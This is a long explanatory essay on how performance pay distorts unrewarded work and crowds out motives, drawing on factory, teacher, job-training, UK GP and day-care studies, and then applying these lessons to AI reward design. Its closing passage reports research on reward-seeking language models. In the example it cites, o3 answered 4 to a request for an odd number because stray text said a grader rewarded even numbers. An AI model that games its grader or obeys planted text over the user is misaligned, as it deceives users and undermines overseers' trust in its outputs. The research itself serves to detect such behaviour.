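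The amount of money probably doesn't explain why the trials differed. An early report on the Indian trial, *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, gives the average bonus as 3% of annual pay. The Kenyan prizes were between 1.8 and 3.6% of annual pay, though only 24 of the 50 schools won any. The tests may matter more, since questions that require understanding are harder to drill for. Teaching well may therefore have been the surest way to earn the Indian bonus. Teaching reading well may also help pupils learn other subjects. But neither trial varied these features, and the schools differed in many other ways.

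### Doctors, and averages across many studies

The evidence on doctors is thinner and mixed, and neither of the studies described here was a randomised trial. In reviewing earlier work, Hong and colleagues say that a study of doctors' pay by Etienne Dumont and others (2008) gives the multitask model some support. They also cite Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010), who found that performance pay had no noticeable effect on either the rewarded or the unrewarded aspects of care.

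*Multitasking at work*, a review from IZA World of Labor, says that the multitask problem occurs in many different settings. It says in its summary for employers that if a firm rewards only some parts of a job, employees will work on those and ignore the others. The trials above don't support a claim that general. Unrewarded work got worse in the factories that paid an hourly wage and was badly neglected in the Munich laboratory, but neither happened among the envelope packers or the Indian teachers.

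Averages across studies also suggest that paying for one measure does not usually harm the rest of the work. Condly (2003) summarises an analysis by Jenkins and colleagues of 47 studies from 1960 to 1996, in which financial incentives raised the quantity of work by 12% and its quality by 3%. *Does Performance-Related-Pay work?* (2023), a later analysis of studies in public administration, found a small positive effect overall that varied with the type of outcome and the country.

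These averages probably make performance pay look safer than it is. Quality is easiest to study where someone already records it, and workers who know about the records have a reason to be careful. Few researchers have paid to inspect every product in secret.

### When does the unrewarded work suffer?

The effect on unrewarded work seems to depend heavily on whether anyone can see that work and act on it. An earlier experiment in one of the factories that Hong and colleagues used paid a bonus for quantity on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and quality did not fall. They also describe an experiment in which an economics journal paid referees to submit their reports by a deadline. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew who they were, stayed as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter. In a well-known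 study of car windscreen installers paid a piece rate, workers who did a bad job had to redo it at their own cost.

The risk also depends on whether tasks compete for time. In Munich, every unit of effort on one task made the other more costly, and workers on a piece rate put little into the unpaid one. The Indian teachers were already in the classroom and could teach harder without giving up another part of the job. A bonus is therefore less likely to harm other work when staff have idle time than when they are fully occupied.

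The effect of the bonus's size is hard to judge because, among these trials, only Butschek and colleagues', which halved a commission, compared a large bonus with a small one. The amount of money alone is a poor guide to harm. Hong and colleagues used the same formula to set the bonus in all their factories, but quality fell only where output rose sharply, which fits the multitask model. The envelope packers didn't speed up, so their piece rate had little chance to do this kind of harm. A sudden jump in the rewarded output is therefore a good reason to inspect the rest of the work.

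Workers' own motivation is the least settled of these influences. The factory workers on an hourly wage made few mistakes before the bonus, even though carelessness carried little risk for them, so something other than pay kept them careful. The bonus outweighed that motive for a day. Among the stylists, the same change in pay had opposite effects on those more interested in the work and those less interested, a difference that didn't show in the average across both groups.

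## Does adding a second measure repair the harm done by the first?

An employer who finds that a bonus has drawn people away from other work can start paying for that work too. In theory, the employer can steer a worker correctly with two flawed measures by choosing the right weight for each. But employers often discover a measure's flaws only after people have started working to it, and the measure they add is also imperfect.

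### The US job training programme

In 1982, Congress set up a job training programme for poor people and others who had trouble finding work. More than 620 local centres ran it with considerable freedom, and those that met the Department of Labor's performance standards received modest budget increases. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) follows the programme's measures over two decades.

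The programme was meant to raise people's earnings above what they would have been without training. Measuring this requires a comparison group that gets no training. An experiment of this kind at 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The department therefore relied on figures it could collect quickly, chiefly the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case. It adjusted each centre's target for the local labour market and the kind of people the centre served.

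But the centres decided when to close a case. When the department tried out such measures in an earlier programme, some centres kept people's cases open for two or three years after last contact, apparently to avoid reporting them as failures. Under the new programme, centres had to close a case after 90 days without training.

This gave centres less freedom to choose when to close a case, but they still used it. If someone had a job when training ended, the centre usually closed the case at once. Otherwise it waited until the person found work or the 90 days ran out. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) reports that this timing raised the measured employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

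Centres also had to decide what to do with their waiting cases at the end of the year. Suppose a centre needs a rate of 64%, has closed 100 cases and has ten unemployed people waiting.

| Closed cases with a job | Best choice at the end of the year |
|---|---|
| 75 of 100 | Close all ten, since the rate stays above 64% |
| 65 of 100 | Close one and carry nine over, since closing two would bring the rate below 64% |
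| 55 of 100 | Close all ten, since this year's reward is already lost |

The centres' records fit this pattern. When a centre was far above or far below its target, it closed unemployed people's cases sooner than when it was near the target.

The department could have corrected for inflated figures by raising the targets, but careful timing may also have harmed the training itself. The centres that timed their reporting most carefully produced the smallest gains in earnings, and people who trained in June, at the end of the programme year, gained less than others. Courty and Marschke conclude that managing the figures took time and effort away from training. Badly run centres may have been worse at training for other reasons too, so the comparison between centres isn't conclusive on its own.

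### New measures and new responses

In 1990, the department replaced the closing-day measures with measures of employment and earnings over the next three months. It hoped to encourage training with lasting benefits. A centre also has less control over whether someone is working three months later.

Courty and Marschke asked centres how they had responded. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered said staff had begun to follow people until the three months were up. One centre called them in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Another offered childcare, transport and clothing allowances. Some staff urged employers to keep people on until the third month. After that, no centre offered further help finding work or contacted the person again.

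Some of this help may have done lasting good, since childcare can help people keep their jobs. But it stopped when the measurement did, which suggests that centres gave it partly to raise employment on the day it was measured. Courty and Marschke propose checking employment on a random date within a longer period, so that centres cannot prepare for a particular day.

The department also dropped a measure of how much each centre spent per trainee who found a job. Officials believed it discouraged longer training, and companies that sold classroom courses had lobbied against it. Heckman and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Marschke that separates the effects of the two changes. The three-month measures seemed to encourage training that raised long-term earnings. But without the cost measure, centres offered more vocational classes, which were the longest and most expensive type of training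 and produced the smallest gains. This offset the benefit of the new measures.

So the cost measure had discouraged longer training, as officials thought, but much of the training it discouraged was not worth the money. The measure may also have led centres to skimp in other ways, so its overall effect is uncertain.

In 2000, a new law extended the follow-up to six months and added surveys of trainees and employers, as well as a comparison of people's earnings before and after training. This comparison gave centres less reason to favour applicants who would have found work anyway. But people often enrol just after their earnings have dropped, so their earnings would probably recover somewhat without any training. In 2002, government auditors still found that the need to meet targets might be deciding who received services.

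Nobody has shown that these revisions made the whole programme more effective. GAO, the US government's audit office, found some gains in the years just after training but no significant effect on earnings or employment after five years. This suggests that a centre could report good employment rates without doing much lasting good. But the finding comes from the experiment at the 16 centres in the late 1980s, before the three-month measures, so we cannot use it to judge whether the later measures were better.

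### Does a measure become less informative once it earns a reward?

In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke (2004) propose a way to detect gaming that researchers cannot observe directly. They estimate how closely a measure correlates with the true goal before and after the measure is rewarded. If the correlation falls, people are probably raising the measure in ways that don't serve the goal.

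Suppose that centres differ in how well they train people, with a variance of 1, and that a measure records this quality plus luck, which also has a variance of 1. The correlation between quality and the measure is then

1/√(1 + 1) = 0.71

Once the measure earns a reward, some centres put a lot of effort into well-timed phone calls and others put in little. If this adds a variance of 2 and is unrelated to the quality of training, the correlation falls to

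1/√(1 + 1 + 2) = 0.50

Courty and Marschke applied the test to the three-month measures and found evidence of such a fall. This is a problem for a designer who chooses a new measure because it followed the goal closely in the past, when nobody had a reason to manipulate it. Courty and Marschke think the only way to find out how easily people can game a measure is to put it into use.

The test requires a separate estimate of the true goal, which most employers lack. It can also miss gaming that is equally common everywhere. If every centre raised its employment rate by ten points through timing alone, all the figures would be inflated, but the correlation would stay the same.

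### Paying doctors on more than 150 indicators

The job training programme relied on a few measures, but the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which the UK introduced for family doctors in April 2004, began with more than 150 indicators. These included whether a practice checked the feet of patients with diabetes and whether patients' blood pressure was under control. Practices earned points for meeting them. According to *How do individuals’ health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply of health care?*, the clinical indicators alone were worth up to about £41,250 to an average practice in the first year and £68,750 in the second. Payments from the whole scheme made up 20 to 25% of practices' income.

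In *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. Eleven had enough data to estimate its effects relative to earlier trends. The table gives the median difference, in percentage points, from those trends.

| Type of care | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| **Payment introduced** | | |
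| All indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Complex tasks, such as eye screening for diabetes | +24.3 | +10.1 |
| Patients' results, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 |
| **Never paid for** | | |
| All indicators | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| **Payment withdrawn** | | |
| All indicators | −10.7 | −12.8 |
| Complex tasks | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Patients' results | −8.0 | −12.7 |

Care was already improving before 2004, so the payments seem to have brought some improvements forward rather than raised quality permanently. The effect was largest in practices that had been doing badly. It was also much larger for tasks that doctors could carry out and record than for results that depended partly on the patient.

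By the third year, care that the scheme had never paid for was slightly worse than the trend predicted. For simple tasks such as routine measurements, the median shortfall was 4.3 points. The multitask model predicts this if paid and unpaid tasks compete for a doctor's time. However, all 19 of these indicators come from one study, and the shortfall is small enough that other changes in the health service could explain it. Even with more than 150 indicators, the scheme left much of a doctor's work unpaid.

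### What happened when the payments stopped

In 2014, the scheme stopped paying for 12 indicators in England. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* examined the records of 2,819 practices with more than 20 million patients. Performance fell on all 12 in the first year but changed little on six indicators that still earned payments.

Records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure fell the most, by 62.3 percentage points. Doctors may have kept giving some of this advice without recording it. But thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid also fell, by 12.1 points, and laboratory results enter the record automatically. So at least some patients were getting less of the care that had earned a payment.

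Scotland ended the whole scheme in 2016, partly to reduce paperwork and give doctors more time with patients. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 indicators in Scotland with the same indicators in England, where payments continued. After three years, ten of the 16 were significantly worse in Scotland. The researchers attributed a gap of 40.2 points to the withdrawal for written care plans for people with serious mental illness, 22.8 for diabetic foot checks and 13.7 for blood pressure control in people with high blood pressure. Flu vaccination did not differ significantly.

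Patients' blood pressure may not have risen as much as the figures suggest. A patient counted as a success only if a reading from the last 12 or 15 months was low enough, so patients who hadn't been measured counted as failures. The indicators also don't measure whether Scottish doctors used the time they saved to give better care of other kinds. Freeing time for such care was one of the reasons for ending the scheme, so a fall in the old indicators doesn't prove that patients were worse off overall.

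Stopping payments tended to lower performance more than starting them raised it. Where researchers had data on both for similar care, the median gain three years after payments began was 1.4 points, while the median loss three years after they ended was 3.9. Morales and colleagues cite screening for problem drinking in England. Payments that began in 2008 brought no improvement, but when they ended in 2015, screening quickly fell below its 2008 level.

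General practices can also replace one set of measures with another. In Tower Hamlets, in east London, they could leave the national scheme without losing money and join a local one meant to reward more holistic care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024) report in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* that 29 of the 36 practices did so, and that their performance on the national scheme's data then fell by a small but statistically significant amount. Those data would not capture most benefits of holistic care.

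England has kept the scheme's core design, although *How does the quality of outcomes framework impact on the quality of life of adult patients with diabetes?* reports calls to fundamentally rethink such payments. Defenders can cite the losses after withdrawal as a reason to keep the scheme, even though the gains from introducing it mostly faded.

### A reminder about one of two measures

Even when a scheme covers both quantity and quality, people may not give each as much attention as its effect on their pay justifies. *The Role of Communication of Performance Schemes* (Englmaier, Roider and Sunde, 2014) tested this on a large European lettuce farm. Ten managers, each leading a team of more than 30 harvest workers, earned a basic wage plus a piece rate for the amount harvested. They lost money for poor quality, and the deductions went into a daily prize fund for the teams with the best quality.

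The piece rate changed from day to day, and managers learned it at headquarters before each shift. In August 2008, staff also reminded five randomly chosen managers of the rate at the start of the shift and posted it on the harvesting machine. They gave no extra reminder about quality, and the pay scheme stayed the same.

The reminder raised output by 3.3 to 3.8% and the managers' daily pay by 4.0 to 4.4%. Quality fell by an estimated 2.4 to 5.4%, but the farm measured it less precisely, and the fall was at most marginally significant. The managers had moved more of their workers to cutting lettuce. The shift was only about a third of a worker per team, but it was enough to account for almost all the extra output.

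Englmaier and colleagues think the managers had been giving too little attention to the piece rate, perhaps because they were concentrating on the quality prizes. The managers may instead have taken the reminder as a sign that the farm now cared more about quantity. The researchers consider this less likely because the effect built up over the month and the managers earned more than before. With only ten managers, it is hard to be sure. But the experiment suggests that adding a measure can change how people respond to the old one, even if its weight stays the same, and that a reminder about one measure can change their response again.

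### Social and environmental targets for executives

Company boards use added measures to correct for a narrow focus on profits and the share price. Many now tie part of a chief executive's pay to social or environmental targets, such as workplace safety or carbon emissions. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, found such targets at about half of the companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US firms. Where companies disclosed the weight, the targets usually determined only a small part of total pay.

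Bebchuk and Tallarita object that the targets cover only a few of the ways a company affects its workers, customers and neighbours, so executives may neglect the rest. In almost every case, outsiders also could not tell whether the targets were demanding or just a way to pay executives more. Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance?*, found that executives at large US companies missed these targets much less often than their financial ones. The targets may have been easy, though executives may also have worked hard to meet them.

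Defenders reply that some investors care about these results and that a board can reasonably pay for them. In *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*, Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2023) studied companies in many countries and found that some social and environmental results improved after companies adopted such targets, but financial performance did not. But the companies chose to adopt the targets, and those already planning to cut emissions may have been more willing to tie pay to the cuts.

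### When a second measure helped

A second measure helped most when people could do well on it only by doing the work their employer wanted. The UK scheme once stopped paying for eight kinds of care without any clear loss of quality. Morales and colleagues explain that doctors still had to do seven of the eight to earn another payment. For example, the scheme no longer paid practices for measuring the blood pressure of patients with heart disease, but it still paid them for keeping it under control, which they could not show without measuring it.

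The second measure also has to be accurate enough to influence what people do. Heckman and colleagues describe a trial at Jobcentre Plus, a British public employment agency, which offered teams bonuses for meeting five targets. The teams placed more people in jobs, which was easy to count, but the bonuses had little effect on service quality, which the agency measured less precisely.

If no accurate measure exists, a supervisor's judgement may work better. In the car dealerships that Heckman and colleagues discuss, owners chose measures that offset each other's faults and gave less weight to those that encouraged short-term thinking or discouraged cooperation. They also paid bonuses based on their own assessment of a manager's work. These practices show that employers expect measures to mislead people and try to correct for it, but not how well the corrections work.

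Finally, the employer has to keep checking how people respond and be willing to change old measures as well as add new ones. The Department of Labor did both, but slowly. Its 90-day rule governed the main measure for most of the 1980s, while centres used the 90 days to improve their figures. When the Department introduced a better measure, it also removed the one that had kept centres from spending more on their least effective training.

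## Can a bonus reduce the very behaviour it rewards?

In the multitask model, a bonus raises effort on the task it rewards, and any harm is to other work. But people sometimes do less of something after an employer starts paying them for it, or more of something after they start being fined for it. One explanation is *crowding out*, in which people become less willing to do something for its own sake once money is involved.

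The formula R′ = R + wF cannot represent this effect because it assumes that adding F leaves R unchanged. A worker's R includes pride, guilt and a sense of duty, and an offer of money may change all of these.

In the earlier example, the worker started with a motive of 1 for each task, and effort on an independent task was 1 + b, where b is the bonus. Suppose that offering any bonus lowers that motive to 0.7, so effort becomes 0.7 + b. A bonus of 0.1 then reduces effort from 1 to 0.8, while a bonus of 0.5 raises it to 1.2. If the employer later withdraws the bonus and the motive doesn't recover, effort drops to 0.7, below its original level.

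Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, describe an experiment in which a very small bonus lowered performance. They paid people 60 Israeli shekels to attempt 50 questions from an IQ test. They promised some of them an extra 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer and said nothing about extra money to the rest. The people promised 0.10 shekels did worst, below even those promised nothing.

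### Why money might weaken a motive

Payment may replace a moral or social reason for behaving a certain way. People who accept a favour usually try not to ask for too much, but customers can buy as much as they like without feeling guilty.

An offer of money may also give workers information. In a 2003 model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, workers are unsure how unpleasant a task is or how much they mind doing it. If the employer offers a bonus, they may infer that the employer expects them to dislike the task. *When Bonuses Backfire* (Alfitian, Sliwka and Vogelsang, 2023) describes a related model in which workers take a bonus as a sign that most people don't do the task without one. A bonus for coming to work might therefore lead them to think that absence is common.

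In a later model by Bénabou and Tirole, a bonus affects a worker's reputation. An employee who never misses a day looks dedicated, but once there is a bonus for attendance, the same record may just suggest that they want the money. This effect should end with the bonus, because good attendance then looks like dedication again. The effect of what workers inferred from the bonus lasts longer, because they remember it afterwards.

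### The day-care fine

Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with the children if parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for parents who came at least ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, they withdrew the fine without explanation. The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week, calculated from the published counts.

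| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, fine withdrawn | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose at all six centres and did not fall when the fine ended, although Gneezy and Rustichini followed the centres for only four more weeks. The fine was small compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour a babysitter earned or the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking. The researchers expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

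Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the waiting teacher as generous and had not wanted to take advantage of her. The fine turned her time into something they could buy. This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high after the fine was removed. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini have to assume that once people see something as a commodity, they continue to see it that way even when it is free.

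Their other explanation doesn't depend on parents feeling guilt or kindness. The contract didn't say what would happen if parents came late, so they may have feared that the centre would eventually exclude their child. The fine suggested to them that the owner planned nothing worse. Parents then tried coming late more often, saw that nothing else happened, and still knew this after the fine ended. If this is right, the best-known example of crowding out may not be one, because completely selfish parents would have behaved the same way.

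Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation. They also mention that lateness may sustain itself, because once one parent is late, the teacher has to stay anyway and a second late parent causes little extra trouble.

### Other tests of fines for lateness

In January 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who collected children late from its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, estimate that late pick-ups fell from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of about 40%.

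This fine differed from the one in Haifa in several ways. It rose with the length of the delay and with family income, from €1 to €10 per quarter of an hour. A family with two parents on the minimum wage paid €12 for an hour's delay, more than either parent earned in that time. The town spent a year planning the scheme with parents and staff, and it told families about the trouble lateness caused staff. It also warned that it might exclude the children of parents who were repeatedly late, so parents had no reason to think a fine was the worst that could happen.

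Any of these differences could explain why lateness fell, and the study had no comparison group. Only 11 centres had complete records for 2012, and Deschamps and Pénin extrapolated from them to all 32. At those 11, late pick-ups between January and May fell from 271 to 157, though they rose at three centres. Staff may have recorded lateness less carefully before the fine, in which case the true fall was larger.

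In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce the Haifa result by surveying people recruited online about imagined situations modelled on the original study. People expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and as often as before once it was removed. There was very little sign that the fine displaced social motives. They acknowledge that a survey is not a field experiment, and that people may not foresee how a real fine would change their behaviour. Still, together with the French figures, their results make it unsafe to assume that fines for lateness usually backfire.

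### What a punishment communicates

If a fine can do harm through what people infer from it, a harmless punishment might work through the message it conveys. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on this idea. Participants expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations preferred it. They also expected people to learn more from a punishment when its purpose was easier to work out. These results fit the experiments with virtual dogs, in which people used rewards mainly to communicate. However, they show only what people expect from punishment, not how anyone behaved after receiving it.

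What people infer from a punishment depends on what they already believe. In an experiment reported in *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025), 358 people read about invented societies in which an authority caught someone doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing". The authority then punished the person harshly, mildly or not at all. When participants knew nothing about the act but believed that the authority cared about justice, they judged the act to be more wrong the more harshly the authority punished it. Punishment changed their view of the act much less if the authority didn't particularly care about justice, or if they already knew how wrong the act was. When an authority punished an act they considered harmless, they thought less of the authority.

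This suggests another reason the Haifa fine could have failed. Parents who thought keeping a teacher waiting was seriously inconsiderate may have taken a fine less than a seventh the size of a parking ticket to mean that the centre didn't mind much.

### A bonus for attendance that raised absence

For a long time, the best field evidence for crowding out came from settings such as day care, where people don't normally expect money to change hands. Alfitian and colleagues therefore tested a bonus in an ordinary workplace, a German supermarket chain that wanted to reduce absence among its apprentices.

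The researchers randomly assigned stores to one of three groups for 2018. In the first, apprentices earned €60 for every three months without an unplanned absence, up to €240 for the year, more than a quarter of a typical month's pay. In the second, they earned a day's holiday instead of each €60. In the third, they were offered no bonus. The analysis covers 346 apprentices in 232 stores.

Apprentices who were offered no bonus missed 4.1% of their working days. The cash bonus raised that rate by an estimated 2.2 percentage points, or about half, which is more than five extra missed days a year for each apprentice. Given the standard error, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 4% increase in the rate to a doubling. Offering extra holiday instead had no clear effect, but only 53 apprentices were in that group.

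Something besides losing the month's bonus must have made absence more attractive to the apprentices. They might have taken more days off in months when they had already lost it, but that can't be the whole explanation, because an apprentice who has lost the month's bonus has the same financial reason to come to work as one who was never offered it.

The bonus could have increased absence by reducing guilt about taking days off. Suppose an apprentice who isn't ill would feel guilt worth €50 for each day off, and the bonus lowers this to €40. A month without absence earns €20 on average, so guilt and lost bonus now total €60 for the first day off, while each further day that month brings only €40 of guilt. The bonus should then make absences rarer but longer. In the experiment, the money bonus did make absences longer, but the share of months without any absence barely changed. Among first-year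 apprentices, that share was about 8 percentage points lower with the money bonus than without a bonus. For the example to produce that result, guilt would have to fall by more than €20 per day off.

Alfitian and colleagues later surveyed the apprentices. Those offered money reported less guilt about missing work when they weren't ill, and felt less obliged by their contract to always come in. The money had no clear effect on how likely they thought a warning or dismissal was, which counts against the explanation that fits the Haifa fine so well. It also had no clear effect on their estimates of how often other apprentices were absent. The researchers conclude that the bonus made absence seem more acceptable, as in Bénabou and Tirole's 2003 model. But they designed the survey after the experiment, and only 104 apprentices answered it.

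The pattern across apprentices also fits this explanation. The whole increase came from first-year apprentices, who had been at the company for only a few months and knew less about what it considered normal. Their absence remained about as high in the first half of 2019, after the bonus had ended. For second-year apprentices, the estimated effect was a small, statistically insignificant reduction in absence.

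Some of the extra days off may have been days when apprentices were ill and should have stayed at home anyway. In the survey, 74% of apprentices without a bonus completely agreed that they sometimes came to work ill, compared with 54% of those offered money.

### An award that made good workers less productive

Gubler, Larkin and Pierce (2016), in *Motivational Spillovers from Awards*, studied an attendance award at one of five industrial laundry plants in the American Midwest and compared changes there with changes at the other four. Each month, the plant recognised everyone who had come on time and had no unexcused absences, and entered them in a draw for one $75 gift card (Nightingale, 2016, *Employee recognition programs can reduce firm-level productivity*).

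Workers who had often been late became more punctual, but some used sick days to stay eligible for the award. Once they were ineligible for that month's award, they went back to coming late. Workers who had excellent attendance before the award was introduced also became less punctual in months when they were no longer eligible. Workers whose earlier attendance had been above average became 8% less efficient at their laundry work, which the award didn't cover. According to Nightingale, the programme reduced the plant's daily productivity by 1.4%.

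The multitask model does not easily explain the drop in efficiency. It predicts that people neglect other work when they put more effort into the rewarded task, but these workers' attendance had little room to improve and sometimes got worse. Gubler and colleagues think the workers resented an award for something they had always done without one, especially when it went to coworkers who had only just started to come on time. The supermarket apprentices, by contrast, showed no sign of thinking the bonus unfair. The laundry company did not choose the plant at random, so another change there could account for part of the difference.

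### How common is crowding out?

Performance pay usually increases the behaviour it rewards, as it did in the Chinese factories and, on average, in the research that Jenkins and colleagues analysed. Alfitian and colleagues acknowledge that such pay works in most field studies in firms. They quote the economist Canice Prendergast, who wrote in 1999 that there was little conclusive evidence of crowding out, particularly in workplaces. Their own experiment is strong evidence that crowding out can happen at work, but it doesn't show that this is common.

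Most earlier studies of attendance bonuses also found that they reduced absence. Many of these studies were small, and only two were field experiments, one with factory workers in South Africa and one with teachers in India. Alfitian and colleagues note that the Indian teachers had been absent about 35% of the time before the bonus. Absence was probably already acceptable to them, so the bonus could hardly have made it seem more acceptable. In most of these studies, the employees had also been in their jobs much longer than the apprentices. Both differences could plausibly explain the better results, but no study deliberately varied either one.

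Crowding out should be easier to notice than the neglect of unmeasured work, because the employer already records the behaviour it pays for. But a comparison group is still important. In a year that began with a severe flu epidemic, absence in the supermarkets rose by 22% among apprentices without a bonus and by 84% among those offered money. Without the apprentices who had no bonus, the company could easily have blamed the flu for the whole 84% rise.

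## How far do lessons from paid workers apply to trained agents?

A bonus can make a worker resentful or ease their guilt about missing work, but a program that learns from rewards doesn't necessarily have such feelings. Evidence about pay therefore applies to AI training only where the two situations are alike in relevant ways. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the two situations in detail and likens a faulty reward to an incomplete contract.

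A complete contract would set out what the worker receives for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Sometimes the parties would also rather settle a point later, when they know more. Developers are in much the same position. They overlook side effects, stop refining a reward because the work is expensive, want things that no known method can turn into a reward, or plan to revise the reward after seeing what it does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so developers should look for the best incomplete reward.

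One lesson for trained agents comes directly from the multitask model. It is easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but hard to reward it for helping traffic flow by accommodating other drivers. The car may therefore drive better overall if its reward for speed is weaker than would be best if speed were all that mattered.

Another lesson comes from selling a business to the person who runs it, who then bears all the consequences of their decisions. For AI, this would mean rewarding a system for the wider results of its work. A program that tags photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for the network's size and advertising revenue, and penalized for bad publicity. But each of these measures is imperfect too, and as with the shop assistant's bonuses, adding even a good measure can make things worse if the old weights stay the same.

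### What people do when the contract is silent

Suppose someone agrees to carry boxes across a room for a fixed sum per box and finds a vase in the way. The worker walks around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that a contract between people also has implied terms, which come from law and custom. A worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. A robot whose reward depends only on boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

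A general penalty for disturbing the surroundings would not solve this. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, breaking the vase hardly matters, unless the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to predict what a community would condemn in a given situation and treat that condemnation as a penalty.

Language models have since learned a great deal about such norms from human writing, so prediction is now much less of an obstacle. But a model can predict the norms and still give them no weight, and training on a reward that leaves them out can teach it to disregard them.

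### Likenesses and differences

An employer offers pay to someone who already has aims, and the worker decides how to respond. A training reward, by contrast, determines how the training algorithm changes the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge this difference, but argue that once a reward departs from what people want, the agent and its designers pursue different ends, much like a worker and an employer.

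Paid workers and trained agents respond differently when a reward ends. Soon after British doctors stopped receiving payments for certain work, they did less of it. ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins after the reward that had encouraged the habit ended, because the habit was by then part of the model and its training data.

Effort also works differently. In the multitask model, tasks compete because work on one makes the other more tiring, but a language model doesn't tire. Its objectives compete when its network is too small to learn both well. They also compete when it has a limited number of tokens or turns, as with the film-editing agent that kept inspecting footage until it ran out of turns, or when no single answer can satisfy both, as when it must choose between a frank answer and a flattering one.

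So doubling every bonus makes a worker try harder, since the cost of effort stays the same, but doubling every part of an agent's reward leaves its optimal policy unchanged. An agent with a fixed token budget and no cost of effort is more like the builder who cared only about total effort. If a token spent on one objective always adds slightly more reward than a token spent on the other, the optimal policy spends the whole budget on the first.

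Many developers do add something like a cost of effort. They subtract a penalty, with weight β, when the model drifts away from its behaviour at the start of training. For a model that gives a single answer to a question, the best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(R′/β)

where R′ is the combined reward. With β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.1 makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to an otherwise identical answer without the bonus. A bonus of 0.5 makes it about 148 times as likely. The starting probabilities play the part of the worker's own motives, and doubling the rewards now does matter, because the penalty for drifting doesn't double with them.

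Workers also dislike risk and can quit, which is why noise in a measure lowers the best bonus rate. An agent that maximises its expected return is indifferent to risk and can't leave, so that reason for a smaller bonus doesn't apply. Noise can still make it harder for the agent to learn which actions earned the reward. In Wang's household simulation, for example, a random bonus made the agent succeed less often.

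The theory of distortion carries over best to trained agents. It assumes only that the agent responds to a weighted sum of measures, whatever the agent feels about them. If the sum favours the wrong mix of behaviour, a worker and a program will both tend towards that mix. The program may go further because, unlike a worker, it isn't held back by extra effort becoming increasingly burdensome.

### An advance that the worker repays

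The closest counterpart to potential-based shaping in ordinary pay is probably an advance, though the match isn't exact. Suppose a client owes a builder $10,000 for a finished house and pays $3,000 of it once the foundations are in. If the builder tears the foundations out, they return the $3,000. A builder who finishes the house receives $10,000 in total, however many times they lay the foundations. A separate $3,000 bonus for each new set of foundations would pay the builder to keep laying and removing them.

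This is only an analogy, but two conditions of the shaping theorem fit it well. If the builder values later money less, the repayment has to include matching interest, just as the added term has to use the agent's own γ. The builder also has to repay the advance even after abandoning the job. Otherwise the builder may do best to take the money and leave, just as an agent may do best to collect the added reward and end the episode in a state with a potential above zero.

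An advance can also help a builder who wants the job but can't afford the materials, much as a potential can help an agent learn behaviour that the base reward already favours. But a person may infer something from the advance, such as trust or an expectation that the job will go badly, and the theorem doesn't cover the effects of such inferences.

### Do language models respond to what a grader wants?

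The meaning of a payment matters a lot to people. Parents in Haifa may have come late because the fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. An agent in a row of four states receives only a number. But a language model has read about tests, graders and the companies that train models, and it could learn to act on that knowledge.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents whatever grades it and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without doing either. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example from late in the training of OpenAI's o3. When a user asked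 for a random odd number but a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

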